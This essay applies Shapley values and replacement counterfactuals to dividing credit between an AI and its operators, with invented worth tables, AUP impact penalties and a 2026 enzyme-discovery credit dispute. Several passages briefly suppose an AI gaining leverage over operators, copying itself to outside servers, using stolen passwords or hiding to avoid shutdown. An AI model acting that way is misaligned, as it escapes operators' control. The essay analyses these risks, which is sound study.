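# Shapley values and replacement counterfactuals for dividing outcomes between an AI and its operators

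## What is being divided, and why it bears on an AI's power

Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve by working together, offers ways to divide a joint outcome among the parties that produced it. The best known is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Another, the replacement counterfactual, compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if someone else had done a given party's work. Both can apply to an AI system and its operators, the people or organisations that run the system and can withhold the computing hardware, access or permission it needs. The resulting shares describe an outcome, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns power, roughly what a system could bring about whether or not its operators cooperated. It is not obvious how much we can infer about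 an AI's power from its share of an outcome.

The question came up in simpler terms in the comments under a post by Alex Turner, who had proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for limiting the damage an AI does while pursuing a badly specified goal. One reader imagined programming an AI to invent a better solar cell. The AI starts with a materials science textbook and ends up knowing materials science. Since knowledge is power, the reader asked whether the AI had already gained some of what AUP is meant to discourage. Another reader worried instead about the AI's owner, who would become richer and more powerful at other people's expense by having a great new solar cell. This reader took AUP to forbid that too, which sounded good but might tempt people to build AIs without AUP.

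What AUP penalises is a change in the agent's own abilities. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can generate at random. For each possible action the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting, and how well it could pursue the same goal after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, rescales the total, multiplies it by a constant λ that sets how harsh the penalty is, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward:

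$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that hid in the factory to avoid being switched off would increase its future abilities, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals also stays able to pursue the right one, which nobody has managed to write down. In small grid-based test worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce the cautious behaviour.

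Turner replied to the second reader that the idealised version of AUP, meaning the concept correctly implemented rather than any particular formula, does not directly penalise power gained for the user. Whether it creates an indirect incentive depends on the idealisations one makes. AUP trades power off against the main goal rather than banning it, so the answer in the textbook case depends on how much power the reading brings compared with other plans. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2021), later asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's abilities and not the human's, since the bad part of a robot breaking his vase seemed to be that he could no longer do things with it. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason, because a human's range of possible actions is hard to quantify. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the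 right thing, there is a limit to how much they can lose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same distinction when it contrasts AUP with its own method, describing the futures that AUP protects as the agent's own options.

So the solar cell could make its owner rich and leave the AI's penalty close to zero, even if some of the new power belongs to the AI. An owner who holds the finished design can dismiss the AI and keep the money. But if the AI has to run the production line every day, the owner's wealth lasts only as long as the AI keeps working, which gives the AI (or whoever else controls it) leverage over the owner that AUP was not built to measure. That same AI might still be powerless if the owner cut the electricity. To tell these situations apart, we need a way to specify what each party adds and what it adds to.

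### Players, coalitions and worth

A player is a party that the analysis treats as a single unit, able to take part or stay out. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the value of the outcome that its members can produce together without the other players.

This invented case has two players, an AI and its operators. The unit could be millions in profit from the solar cell, or anything else that stays the same throughout.

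| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The AI alone | 0 |
| The operators alone | 60 |
| The operators and the AI | 100 |

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the coalition's worth when that player joins. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes this for teams of language models as how much a model adds at the point where it joins. The AI adds 40 if it joins the operators and nothing if it starts alone. The operators add 100 if they join the AI and 60 if they start alone.

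These figures rule out the simplest scheme, which credits each player with whatever it adds to the other, because the credits would total 140 (40 plus 100) and there is only 100 to divide. Crediting each player with what it can produce alone distributes only 60 and leaves 40 unassigned. That 40 is hard to assign because it exists only when both players are present, so either can claim to have made it possible.

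The 40 also depends on who the operators are. Better operators, who could reach 90 without the AI, might gain only 10 from the same system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI's information on its own from the value it adds to what a particular person already knows. For an expert whose knowledge overlaps with the AI's, the added value can be close to zero even though the same AI would be useful to a novice. Benchmarks that test an AI alone can therefore be a misleading guide to how much it will help a given user. In the invented case the difference runs the other way, because the AI is worth nothing alone but adds 40 to what its operators achieve.

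Three different questions arise from the example.

Attributing anything from 0 to 40 of the 100 to the AI is defensible on the figures above. Choosing a number in that range requires a principle of division, such as the Shapley value.

The table's figure of 60 is for operators with nothing in the AI's place, so it does not show how much they would lose if another system did the work. If a rival system of nearly the same quality is for sale, they would lose very little, no matter how much of the actual solar cell came from the AI's calculations. This loss matters for bargaining because it is the most that the AI could make them lose by withholding its work.

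The table's 0 for the AI alone measures only the solar cells it could produce if the operators refused to help it. An AI that had copied itself to a stranger's servers might produce no solar cells and still be able to do a great deal. Turner and colleagues, in later work that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews, understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is much broader than the worth of one coalition for one outcome.

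How much an AI's operators would lose without it doesn't determine how much it could do without them. If an AI is the only one of its kind and runs on a single locked machine, its operators would lose a lot without it, but it could do nothing without them. An ordinary model that has obtained someone's passwords might manage quite well on its own, even though its operators could replace it the same day.

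### Choices that come before the arithmetic

All of this takes the numbers in the table as given. Somebody has to choose them, and the choices do much of the work.

One choice is whose valuation to use. The commenter who worried about the solar cell's owner was in effect pointing out that 100 to the owner is not 100 to everyone. Suppose that 30 of the AI's 40 came from sales that competing firms lost. Then the AI adds 40 for its operators and 10 for the world at large, and both figures are correct. A firm dividing its profits and a regulator assessing public benefit can therefore correctly get different shares from the same formula and the same events. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026), a study of credit for intellectual work, uses the wider valuation, with the total representing social welfare, the value that the community derives from the work. It also assumes that an extra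 contributor never lowers the value of a group. That is reasonable for proofs and software libraries, but less safe for an AI whose product harms people outside the firm, because its marginal contribution could be negative on the wider valuation.

Another choice is who counts as a party. A dispute from September 2026 shows how much this can matter. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, announced that its AI agents had found a new group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, and described this as "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". The company credited its own scientists with only high-level direction (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for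 four years. They had not yet published, but they had regularly used Claude in their work for the past three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes with it (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, first published in The New York Times). He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre said that he could not be sure his work had played a part, and that coincidences happen.

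The parties to this dispute disagree about who belongs on the list of contributors, not about how to divide credit once the list is agreed. In the invented example, suppose that the AI's contribution depends entirely on an outside researcher's findings, and that the operators cannot use the findings without the AI. With the researcher as a third player, all three together reach 100, and removing either the AI or the researcher lowers the total by 40, to 60. The two-player table counted the findings as part of the AI. Anthropic denies that anything like this happened with the enzymes, and Mestre cannot prove that it did. An analyst could also lengthen the list by entering the 950 agents that Anthropic ran as separate players instead of one, or by adding whoever collected the DNA in the databases that the agents searched.

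The enzyme case also shows that "without the AI" can mean different things, each of which gives the AI a different contribution to the discovery. Anthropic's agents searched for 21 hours, and the company estimated, in a statement quoted by Scripps News, that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Without the AI, the finding might not exist today, or it might arrive some months late. If Mestre is right that the unpublished finding in Copenhagen is the same one, it would already exist.

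Turner and colleagues faced a similar problem when deciding what AUP should compare an action with. They considered three baselines: the state of the world at the start, the state it would have reached had the agent never acted, and the state that follows if the agent does nothing from the present moment on. They chose the last, which they call stepwise inaction, because comparison with a world where the agent never acted produces odd incentives. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway, since the vase would have been gone without the robot. Stepwise inaction has a problem too, which Filan raised in the AXRP interview with an example from Victoria Krakovna's work. A robot opens a door, and the wind will now wreck the room unless the robot shuts it again. The room would be wrecked if the robot did nothing from then on,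 so the wrecked room becomes the baseline and shutting the door counts as interference. Turner said he did not yet know a cleaner way to draw the line.

For the operators, the three baselines are what they produced before they had the AI, what they would be producing now if they had never adopted it, and what they could produce if they suddenly lost it. In a firm that has let its engineers go since adopting the AI, the first two figures might both be 60 and the third only 30. If output with the AI stays at 100, the AI's marginal contribution rises from 40 under the first two baselines to 70 under the third. The increase comes from the operators becoming worse at managing without the AI, not from the AI doing better work. That is a poor reason to give the AI more credit, but it does suggest quite strongly that the AI has gained power over them.

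It would be convenient if a fair rule of division could take care of such alternatives by itself. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that, under standard axioms, it cannot. They let a creator choose among several ways of reaching the same result, each with its own table of worths, and ask whether credit for the way actually chosen can depend on the tables for the others. Suppose that a rule never assigns negative credit, always hands out exactly the total, and is additive, so that credit for two games combined is the sum of the credits for each. Split the problem into the route taken and all the routes not taken. Along the route taken, the second part is worth nothing, so there is nothing in it to hand out and every player gets zero from it. The credit that remains is whatever the actual route yields alone. (The published proof needs only a weaker condition than additivity, a form of diminishing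 returns.)

The result creates a bad incentive if the rule also gives nothing to players who contribute nothing. A creator who cares only about credit will then prefer a route worth 0.01 that is all her own work to a route worth 1 that rests entirely on someone else's work.

Under the theorem, alternatives can affect the AI's credit only through the definition of the game, as Doron-Arad and Mossel point out. In the solar-cell case, a rival system on the market changes the AI's credit only if somebody decides beforehand that "the operators alone" includes operators who have bought that system, and so replaces the 60 with a higher number.

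## The Shapley value for one AI and its operators

What each party adds depends on who arrives first, even with the table fixed at 60 for the operators alone and 100 for both parties. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed treating every order of arrival as equally likely and giving each player the average of what it adds when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | The AI adds | The operators add | Total |
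|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Operators first | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 20 | 80 | 100 |

So the AI's credit is 20 and the operators' is 80. The orders are only a device for averaging, and using them doesn't require believing that the AI was ever there before the operators.

With n players in the set N, the credit of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

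The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, because those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

One could also ignore the orders and take a plain average over coalitions. Acharya and de Raaij (2026), in the Harvard lecture notes *Feature Attribution*, explain why Shapley's version is less arbitrary than it looks. Under random orders, a player is equally likely to find any number of the others already present. With many players, a plain average would give nearly all the weight to medium-sized coalitions. The two methods give the same result when there are only two players.

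For one AI and one operator the sum has only two terms:

$$\phi_{\text{AI}}=\tfrac12\,v(\text{AI})+\tfrac12\,\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{operators})\bigr]$$

The AI's credit is half its standalone worth plus half of what it adds to the operators, which here is 0 + 20 = 20. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for pairs of language-model agents that negotiate over pay. The formula is equivalent to letting each party keep what it could produce alone and splitting the rest equally.

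The AI's share therefore falls by half a point for every point that the operators could produce without it. It would get 5 with the skilled operators, who could reach 90 by themselves, and 35 with the firm that has let its engineers go and would now manage only 30. The shares can differ in this way even if the AI does identical work in all these firms.

The same division can come from a different table. Suppose that the AI could produce 20 alone, the operators 80 alone, and the two together 100. Cooperation now adds nothing, and the formula again gives 20 and 80. A credit of 20 is thus compatible with an AI that can do nothing without its operators and with one that could produce the whole 20 without them. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the AI's standalone worth separately, because the formula averages it with what the AI adds to the operators' output.

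### The axioms, when one party is a machine

Shapley defended the average by writing down conditions, or axioms, and proving that it is the only rule that meets them all. Modern accounts usually list four axioms: efficiency, the null-player condition, additivity and symmetry. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, his own list had three, because the first covered both efficiency and the null player.

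Efficiency means that the credits add up to the worth of the full coalition. The average meets this condition because, in every order, each player's contribution is measured from the total reached by the players before it, so the contributions sum to 100. Applying efficiency to an AI and its operators assumes that the listed players account for the whole outcome. Luck and the people whose writing the AI learned from get no share unless someone enters them as players. The division also assigns 20 to an AI that has no bank account. If the operators collect that 20 on the AI's behalf, they receive the full 100, and the division doesn't change anyone's income. It might still be informative about who or what produced the result.

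The Shapley value gives no credit to a null player, meaning one that never changes the worth of any coalition. An AI that told its operators only what they already knew would get nothing, which seems right. A human supervisor who checks everything the AI does and never finds a reason to step in is a harder case. She is a null player if worth means the value of what actually happened. But if worth is an average over what might have happened, including cases where the AI goes wrong, she may deserve a good deal of credit. The null player axiom is therefore harmless only if someone has first chosen a sensible definition of worth.

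Additivity lets operators who sell the solar cell in two countries calculate each party's credit in each country and add the results. Acharya and de Raaij find additivity harder to argue for than the null-player and symmetry conditions, and think that a reasonable rule might violate it. Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, connects additivity with an attitude to risk. Someone who values a place in a game additively is indifferent between a coin toss over two games and a single game whose worths are the averages of the two, so additivity does not fit an owner who fears ruin more than she enjoys a windfall.

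Working project by project also requires that the values in the separate tables add up to the values for the projects combined. A firm might survive losing its AI on either of two projects but go bankrupt if it lost the AI on both. Its combined worth without the AI is then lower than the sum of the two separate figures, so working project by project would understate the AI's credit.

Symmetry requires equal credit for two players who would make the same difference to every coalition. It does not apply directly to the example, because the operators can produce 60 alone and the AI can produce nothing alone, but additivity lets us split the table into two parts. In the first part, 60 appears whenever the operators are present. The AI is a null player there, so it gets nothing, and by efficiency the operators get all 60. In the second part, 40 appears only when both parties are present, so by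 symmetry each gets 20. Adding the parts again gives the AI 20 and the operators 80, this time without considering orders of arrival. All of the AI's credit comes from the second part, so it depends on the symmetry axiom.

### Should a tool and its user split the gain equally?

Suppose a carpenter makes furniture worth 60 by hand and 100 with a power saw. A player, as defined earlier, can choose to take part or stay out, and the saw can't. If the carpenter owns the saw, there is only one player, worth 100, and the carpenter owes the saw nothing. If a neighbour owns it, the neighbour can refuse to lend it, so the carpenter may well owe the neighbour something, and 20 is a plausible first guess at the rent.

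When the Shapley value is used to decide who gets paid, the player labelled "the AI" stands for whoever can grant or withhold the AI's work. That might be a company that licenses the model to the operators, or the AI itself if it can refuse. If the operators own the AI and it does whatever they tell it, counting it as a second player assumes a negotiation that will never happen.

Such shares have uses besides payment. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys work that uses the Shapley value to measure responsibility, the fraction of an effect attributable to an agent's behaviour. The agent can be a person, a coalition, a piece of software or a device on a network. Since nobody bargains with a network device, the equal split needs a different defence here. The obvious defence is that neither party produces any of the 40 without the other,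 so the table gives no reason to favour either. This argument is fair as long as the table contains everything relevant.

Players often differ in ways that the symmetry axiom ignores. In *On weighted Shapley values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) observe that asymmetry arises naturally when players stand for groups of unequal size. They also mention projects that need more effort from one player than from the other, and players who differ in bargaining ability. According to Kalai and Samet, people usually justify the symmetry axiom by assuming that the players are alike in every respect except for the numbers in the game, an assumption they consider unrealistic for many applications.

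Some of these complaints are about the numbers used rather than the Shapley value itself. Hua and colleagues describe an escape room with two agents, in which one must lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave by the door and gain 10. Neither gains anything without the other. The net total is 9, so each gets 4.5, which means the agent that escapes transfers 5.5 to the other. Symmetry doesn't disadvantage the agent that pulled the lever, because its loss is subtracted before the division. Similarly, if running the AI costs 10 in electricity that the table left out, the joint worth is 90 and the AI's credit falls to 15. We can correct for effort in this way whenever we can measure it in the same unit as the outcome.

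Bargaining ability is harder to handle. Shapley meant the value to summarise how much each position in a game is worth to the person playing it, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Lloyd Shapley a founding giant of game theory*. The economist Alvin Roth later made this precise, in work that Ertemel builds on. Roth imagined a person deciding how much a position in a game is worth. If r players are all needed to produce a prize, this person values being one of them as much as a 1/r chance of getting the whole prize. Roth called this attitude neutrality to strategic risk. With two players, it gives an equal split.

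Not everyone would have that attitude about every position. Someone might reasonably value the position of an AI that its operators can pause, copy or retrain at well below an even chance of the 40, and the position of an AI that runs a city's water supply at more than that. The table is the same in both cases, so the equal split is a guess about bargaining, and the table contains no evidence for or against it.

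### Weighted shares

Shapley himself introduced a version without symmetry. In a weighted Shapley value each player has a positive weight, and players who produce something jointly divide it in proportion to their weights. "Something produced jointly" has an exact meaning here. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth left over after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets. The operators' dividend is 60, the AI's is 0, and the pair's is 100 − 60 − 0 = 40. Writing w for the weights,

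$$\phi^{w}_{\text{AI}}=v(\text{AI})+\frac{w_{\text{AI}}}{w_{\text{AI}}+w_{\text{operators}}}\,\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{AI})-v(\text{operators})\bigr]$$

With equal weights, the AI's credit is the ordinary 20. If the operators have three times the AI's weight, its credit is 10. Kalai and Samet show that this weighted value is also an average over orders of arrival, but the orders are not equally likely. The order is filled from last place to first, and a player with more weight is more likely to be placed last. With weights of 1 and 3, the AI arrives last a quarter of the time, so its credit is a quarter of 40, or 10.

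*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), a paper on dividing road tolls, gives an example with three players whose ordinary Shapley values are 30, 45 and 15. Doubling the second player's weight changes these to 20, 60 and 10. Both other players lose because the second player shares a dividend with each of them, 60 with the first and 30 with the third, and now takes a larger part of both.

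Kalai and Samet also allow players to be ranked. A lower-ranked player gets nothing from any dividend it shares with a higher-ranked player, even if the lower-ranked player is indispensable. If the operators outrank the AI, they get the whole 40 and the AI gets no credit, which is how most people would treat the carpenter's saw. The AI would still keep anything it could produce alone. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) places such rules in a larger family that drops symmetry so that some players can have priority over others, but keeps the other axioms.

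The problem is that, with two players, an analyst can give the AI any credit s strictly between 0 and 40 by setting the weights in the ratio s to 40 − s. An analyst who thinks the AI deserves 5 will choose weights of 1 to 7, so the weights only restate the share the analyst already had in mind. Kalai and Samet acknowledge that their axioms require some set of weights but don't recommend one. They suggest considering bargaining ability, patience or past experience when choosing the weights.

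The traits that determine bargaining power, such as patience, are hard to observe in an AI, and it is not clear what patience would mean for a system that its operators can pause. Setting the AI's weight according to how well it could bargain also creates a worse problem for anyone who hopes to learn about its power from its credit. The credit will be high when the AI is in a strong position, but only because we built that into the weight, so the credit is not evidence of that strength.

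Ertemel's paper offers a partial reply by showing how one could recover weights from a person's judgements. Suppose the AI and one other player can produce a prize only together, and a person is asked what chance of having the prize alone would be exactly as good as holding the AI's position. If she answers one in four, the AI's weight is 1 and the other player's is 3. Her answer can be checked for consistency only when there is a third player. If she weighs the AI and a developer at 1 to 2, and the developer and a deployer equally, then she must also weigh the AI and the deployer at 1 to 2, and give the AI a fifth of any prize that requires all three. If her direct answers differ from these, no set of weights represents her views.

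So the weights can at least be wrong as a description of someone's opinion. But someone still has to choose whose opinion to use, and the operators may well choose differently from anyone speaking for the AI. Ertemel also notes that the results concern exact indifference, and that a real experiment would need a way to handle errors in people's answers.

### How many operators are there?

Kalai and Samet identify one case in which weights follow from facts about the players. When each player is a group that can act only if every member takes part, weighting each group by its number of members gives the same result as entering every member as a separate player and using the ordinary, unweighted value. Conversely, anyone who decides how many players to list is in effect choosing weights.

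Suppose the operators are in fact two companies, a developer that trains the AI and a deployer that puts it to use, and that nothing at all gets made unless both take part. The developer and the deployer produce 60 together without the AI, all three produce 100, and every other coalition produces 0. The AI now adds something only if it arrives last. That happens in a third of the orders, so its credit is 40/3, or about 13.3, and each company gets about 43.3. With n such operators the AI arrives last in one order out of n + 1, and its credit is

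$$\phi_{\text{AI}}=\frac{40}{n+1}$$

The AI's Shapley value is 4 with nine operators and 0.4 with ninety-nine. In each case, the AI does the same work, and 40 would be lost if it stopped.

The AI's credit falls as the number of operators grows because the outcome requires all of them. If any one of the n operators could do the operators' whole part alone, the AI would add 40 whenever at least one operator arrived before it, which happens in n of every n + 1 orders. Its credit would then rise with the number of operators.

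| How the operators enter the game | The AI's credit | The operators' joint credit |
|---|---|---|
| As one party | 20 | 80 |
| As two, both needed | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| As nine, all needed | 4 | 96 |
| As two, either of them enough | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| As nine, any one of them enough | 36 | 64 |

Adding an operator can also leave the AI's credit unchanged. If the 60 requires both companies but the AI needs only the deployer to add the 40, the AI and the deployer still split the 40 equally. The AI gets 20, the deployer 50 and the developer 30.

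The AI can also be subdivided. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) treats an AI agent's separate skills as players. If the AI in the example consisted of three skills, all necessary for the 40, the skills would together receive 30 of it and the single operator would receive 10.

A fall in the AI's credit is clearly a mistake when it happens only because the list of players counts one operator as two. Suppose a company sets up a subsidiary and transfers half of its engineers to it. On paper there are now two necessary operators, and their joint credit rises from 80 to 86.7, even though nobody has done more work and the same directors still decide everything. If the division determined who got paid, every operator would have a reason to split itself into as many pieces as possible.

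The lower figure is easier to defend when the operators are two independent companies. Either company can stop the whole project, and the AI can stop the extra 40 by withdrawing, so three parties hold a veto over that 40 instead of two. If credit is meant to summarise how good a position is to hold, it should be lower when more parties have to agree. In practice, operators should be counted separately if each could refuse when the others agreed, as a developer and an unrelated customer could but two departments under one chief executive could not.

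Even so, 40/(n + 1) reflects the number of necessary parties, not how much the AI did. An advanced AI may depend on a chip maker, a data centre, a power company and a licensing authority. If an analyst counts each as a separate indispensable party, the AI's share will be very small, as it would be for almost any AI. A small share obtained this way is no reason to think the AI is unimportant or easy to do without.

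The Owen value makes it possible to list all the operators and still keep the original division between them and the AI. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a guide to such measures. It averages in two stages, first between groups and then within them. With the developer and the deployer in one group, the AI keeps its 20 and the companies get 40 each. However, this method does not preserve symmetry between individuals. Of the 40 that needs all three, the AI gets 20 and each company gets 10, although no two of them could produce any of it. Someone also has to choose the groups. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the grouping changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. It would be wrong to say that an AI "lost" 6.7 in credit between a report that listed one operator and a report that listed two.

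### Negative shares

A party's credit is negative when, on average over the orders, its arrival makes the outcome worse. With two parties, the AI's credit is negative when its standalone worth and the joint worth add up to less than the operators could have produced alone. Suppose the AI would produce 0 alone and the operators 60, but together they produce only 50 because the AI makes errors that the operators fail to catch. The AI's credit is 0 + ½(50 − 60) = −5, and the operators' credit is 55. The two share the loss of 10 equally, as they shared the gain, because it took both of them to produce it.

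The sign of the AI's credit can depend on whose gains and losses the valuation counts. Suppose an AI adds 40 to the operators' profits and does 70 worth of harm to people outside the firm. If only the firm's profits count, the AI's credit is 20. If the outsiders' losses also count, the joint worth is 30 and the AI's credit is −15.

*SAVOIR* (2026), a study that assigns credit to single utterances in a conversation, treats a low or negative share as a sign that an utterance was redundant or even harmful. Redundancy makes a share small, because redundant players split the value they duplicate, but a share falls below zero only if the player's arrival reduces the total in at least one order of arrival.

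The AI's credit can also be positive when removing the AI would improve the outcome. Suppose the AI could produce 30 alone and the operators 60 alone, but they get in each other's way and produce only 50 together. The AI's credit is 15 − 5 = 10, yet removing the AI would raise the outcome from 50 to 60. Naudot and colleagues show that the sign of a player's credit and the effect of removing that player can disagree in general, but not if every player raises the worth of every coalition it joins.

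Weights make the division of losses even stranger. If the AI has three times the operators' weight because it bargains well, it takes 30 of a joint gain of 40. But in the case where the joint outcome drops from 60 to 50, it also bears 7.5 of the loss of 10, though a good bargainer would presumably have pushed the loss onto the operators. Ranking the operators above the AI gives a more natural result, because they then take all of the gain and bear all of the loss, as one expects of people who own a tool.

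Whether a share can be negative depends on whether the parties can choose to act separately. A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never do worse by joining. Acharya and de Raaij give an example of a game that isn't superadditive, in which two students save $6 by sharing a taxi. A third student needs a long detour, so one taxi for all three costs $40. Separate rides would have cost $33, so the saving disappears, and the third student's marginal contribution to the other two is −6. The two would have done better without him, but in this game a coalition has to ride together.

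Operators who can recognise and discard the AI's bad work can always fall back on their standalone worth of 60, so the joint worth cannot drop below 60, and an AI with a standalone worth of zero cannot have a negative credit. If such an AI does have a negative credit, the operators either did not notice the harm in time or could not keep the AI out of the result.

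## Comparing the AI with the system that would replace it

Operators who lost one AI would normally look for another, so they might produce more than the 60 in the table. Suppose a second system, B, is on sale and the operators would produce 84 with it.

The removal counterfactual is the actual outcome minus the outcome with the AI absent and nothing in its place:

$$\text{removal}=v(\text{both})-v(\text{operators})=100-60=40$$

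The replacement counterfactual is the actual outcome minus the outcome with the best available substitute in the AI's place. Let w_j be what the operators would produce with option j, and count doing without as one of the options, worth 60. Then

$$\text{replacement}=v(\text{both})-\max_j w_j=100-84=16$$

B would have added the other 24 of the 40 anyway. The replacement counterfactual is never larger than the removal counterfactual, because the operators can always work without a replacement. But it can be negative. If B would produce 105, the replacement counterfactual is −5 and the operators would have done better to choose B, even though the AI still adds 40 to what they could produce unaided.

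The AI's credit stays at 20 unless B is added to the game as a player, a case the next section covers. The replacement counterfactual is therefore lower than the credit if B would produce more than 80, and higher if B would produce less.

### Counterfactuals that do not add up

Like the simplest scheme of division earlier, removal counterfactuals add up to more than the outcome of 100. The AI's is 40 and the operators' is 100, which makes 140. Replacement counterfactuals can add up to less than the outcome. If another firm could run the same AI and produce 95, the present operators' replacement counterfactual is 5. Adding the AI's 16 makes 21.

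In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere prefers the Shapley value to counterfactual impact because maximising the latter can lead donors to choose worse projects. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and often measure their impact by what would have happened without them. In an example he takes from another writer, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim all 15 units, since P would fail without either gift. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10. Donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose P, which produces 15 units of good instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for the separate projects, so donors who maximised their Shapley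 values would fund Q and R.

Dividing each counterfactual impact by the number of contributors would fix this case but not that of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and half of zero is still zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each replicate the language model GPT-2 and release it freely, and the first release causes all 10 million units of damage. Each person can point out that the others would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units.

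In another of his cases, a substitute pushes the sum of the counterfactual impacts below the total, but not to zero. A charity, AMF, spends $1 million on bednets against malaria. Otherwise, the British aid department DFID would have spent $500,000 on nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as valuable, so the total is worth $1.25 million of nets. AMF's counterfactual impact is $750,000, because without it there would still have been $500,000 of nets, and DFID's is $250,000. The two add up to $1 million. The Shapley values are $875,000 for AMF and $375,000 for DFID, which add up to the total.

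These examples show that counterfactuals are a poor way to divide an outcome. They may still be a good way to make decisions, since someone deciding what to do doesn't need to add her impact to anyone else's.

### Deciding what to do and deciding who gets credit

Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. She should complete P. But if she compares her Shapley values from the original example, 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, she will fund Q and waste Bob's money.

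A defender of the Shapley value can reply that Alice has analysed the wrong game. Bob has no choice left to make, so his payment is part of the circumstances and Alice is the only player. This reply is correct, but Sempere himself notes that with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value, so the reply gives up the improvement the Shapley value was supposed to offer.

The example is weaker evidence against counterfactual reasoning than it first appears, even before anyone has paid. If Alice expects Bob to fund R, her gift would achieve nothing at P and 10 at Q, so by counterfactual reasoning she should fund Q. If she expects Bob to fund P, she should fund P too. Either pattern can persist once both donors expect it, and they could settle on the better one by talking. They end up with the worse one if each chooses the gift that will let them claim the most credit afterwards,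 or if each expects the other to choose that way.

Talking is harder with many parties. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100, or each do something worth 10 alone, for a total of 200. If they choose by their Shapley values, all twenty take the better option without any discussion. He also describes Alice, who waits until Bob has donated so that she can treat his gift as given and claim all 15 units. If she does this every year, Bob will presumably start waiting too. So the main question is often whether other people's choices are really fixed, and they usually aren't for a large buyer or funder that deals with the same parties repeatedly.

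With that qualification, a counterfactual helps someone decide what to do, while a Shapley value helps a group decide who gets credit. The forum post *Shapley values an introductory example* claims that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct, but that Shapley values have several properties that common sense favours.

Operators choosing between the AI and B need the replacement counterfactual. They should pay up to 16 more for the AI than for B. If they paid 20 more because the AI's credit is 20, they would end up 4 worse off than with B. Using the removal counterfactual would be a bigger mistake, because it would seem to justify paying 40 for the AI even if B were free. Credit matters when the operators have to divide the proceeds or the blame. It can also affect later decisions, since a developer who expects to receive no more than 16 may not build the next system.

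Replacement counterfactuals also address a weakness that *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) finds in removal counterfactuals and Shapley values, which can both give too much credit to someone who only passes on information. In its example, Peter Parasite hears of an altruistic project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. He telephones Anna Altruist, who provides all the money and does all the work. If Anna would never have heard of the project otherwise, Peter's removal counterfactual is the whole project, and his Shapley value is half of it. An AI that forwards one important email could be credited with a whole business deal in the same way. But if any cheap email filter would have forwarded it, the AI's replacement counterfactual is zero. That seems right for operators deciding what to pay, though it wouldn't help if the AI were the only system able to find the email.

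Operators can still go wrong by testing systems one at a time. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, imagine a farmer who needs a lump of hardened magma moved from her field, which takes two people to lift. The first worker would add nothing alone, so a farmer who assumed that the next would add as little would never hire anybody. Likewise, an AI that writes software and another that tests it might each add nothing alone and 40 together. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value solves the problem in principle but needs far more information than anyone has when assessing aid charities. An operator can often manage with less information by comparing the few combinations of systems available.

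### The choice of baseline

"Without the AI" could mean that nothing replaces it, or that the previous model, a human team or the best rival does. The figures for the previous model and the human team are also invented for the running example.

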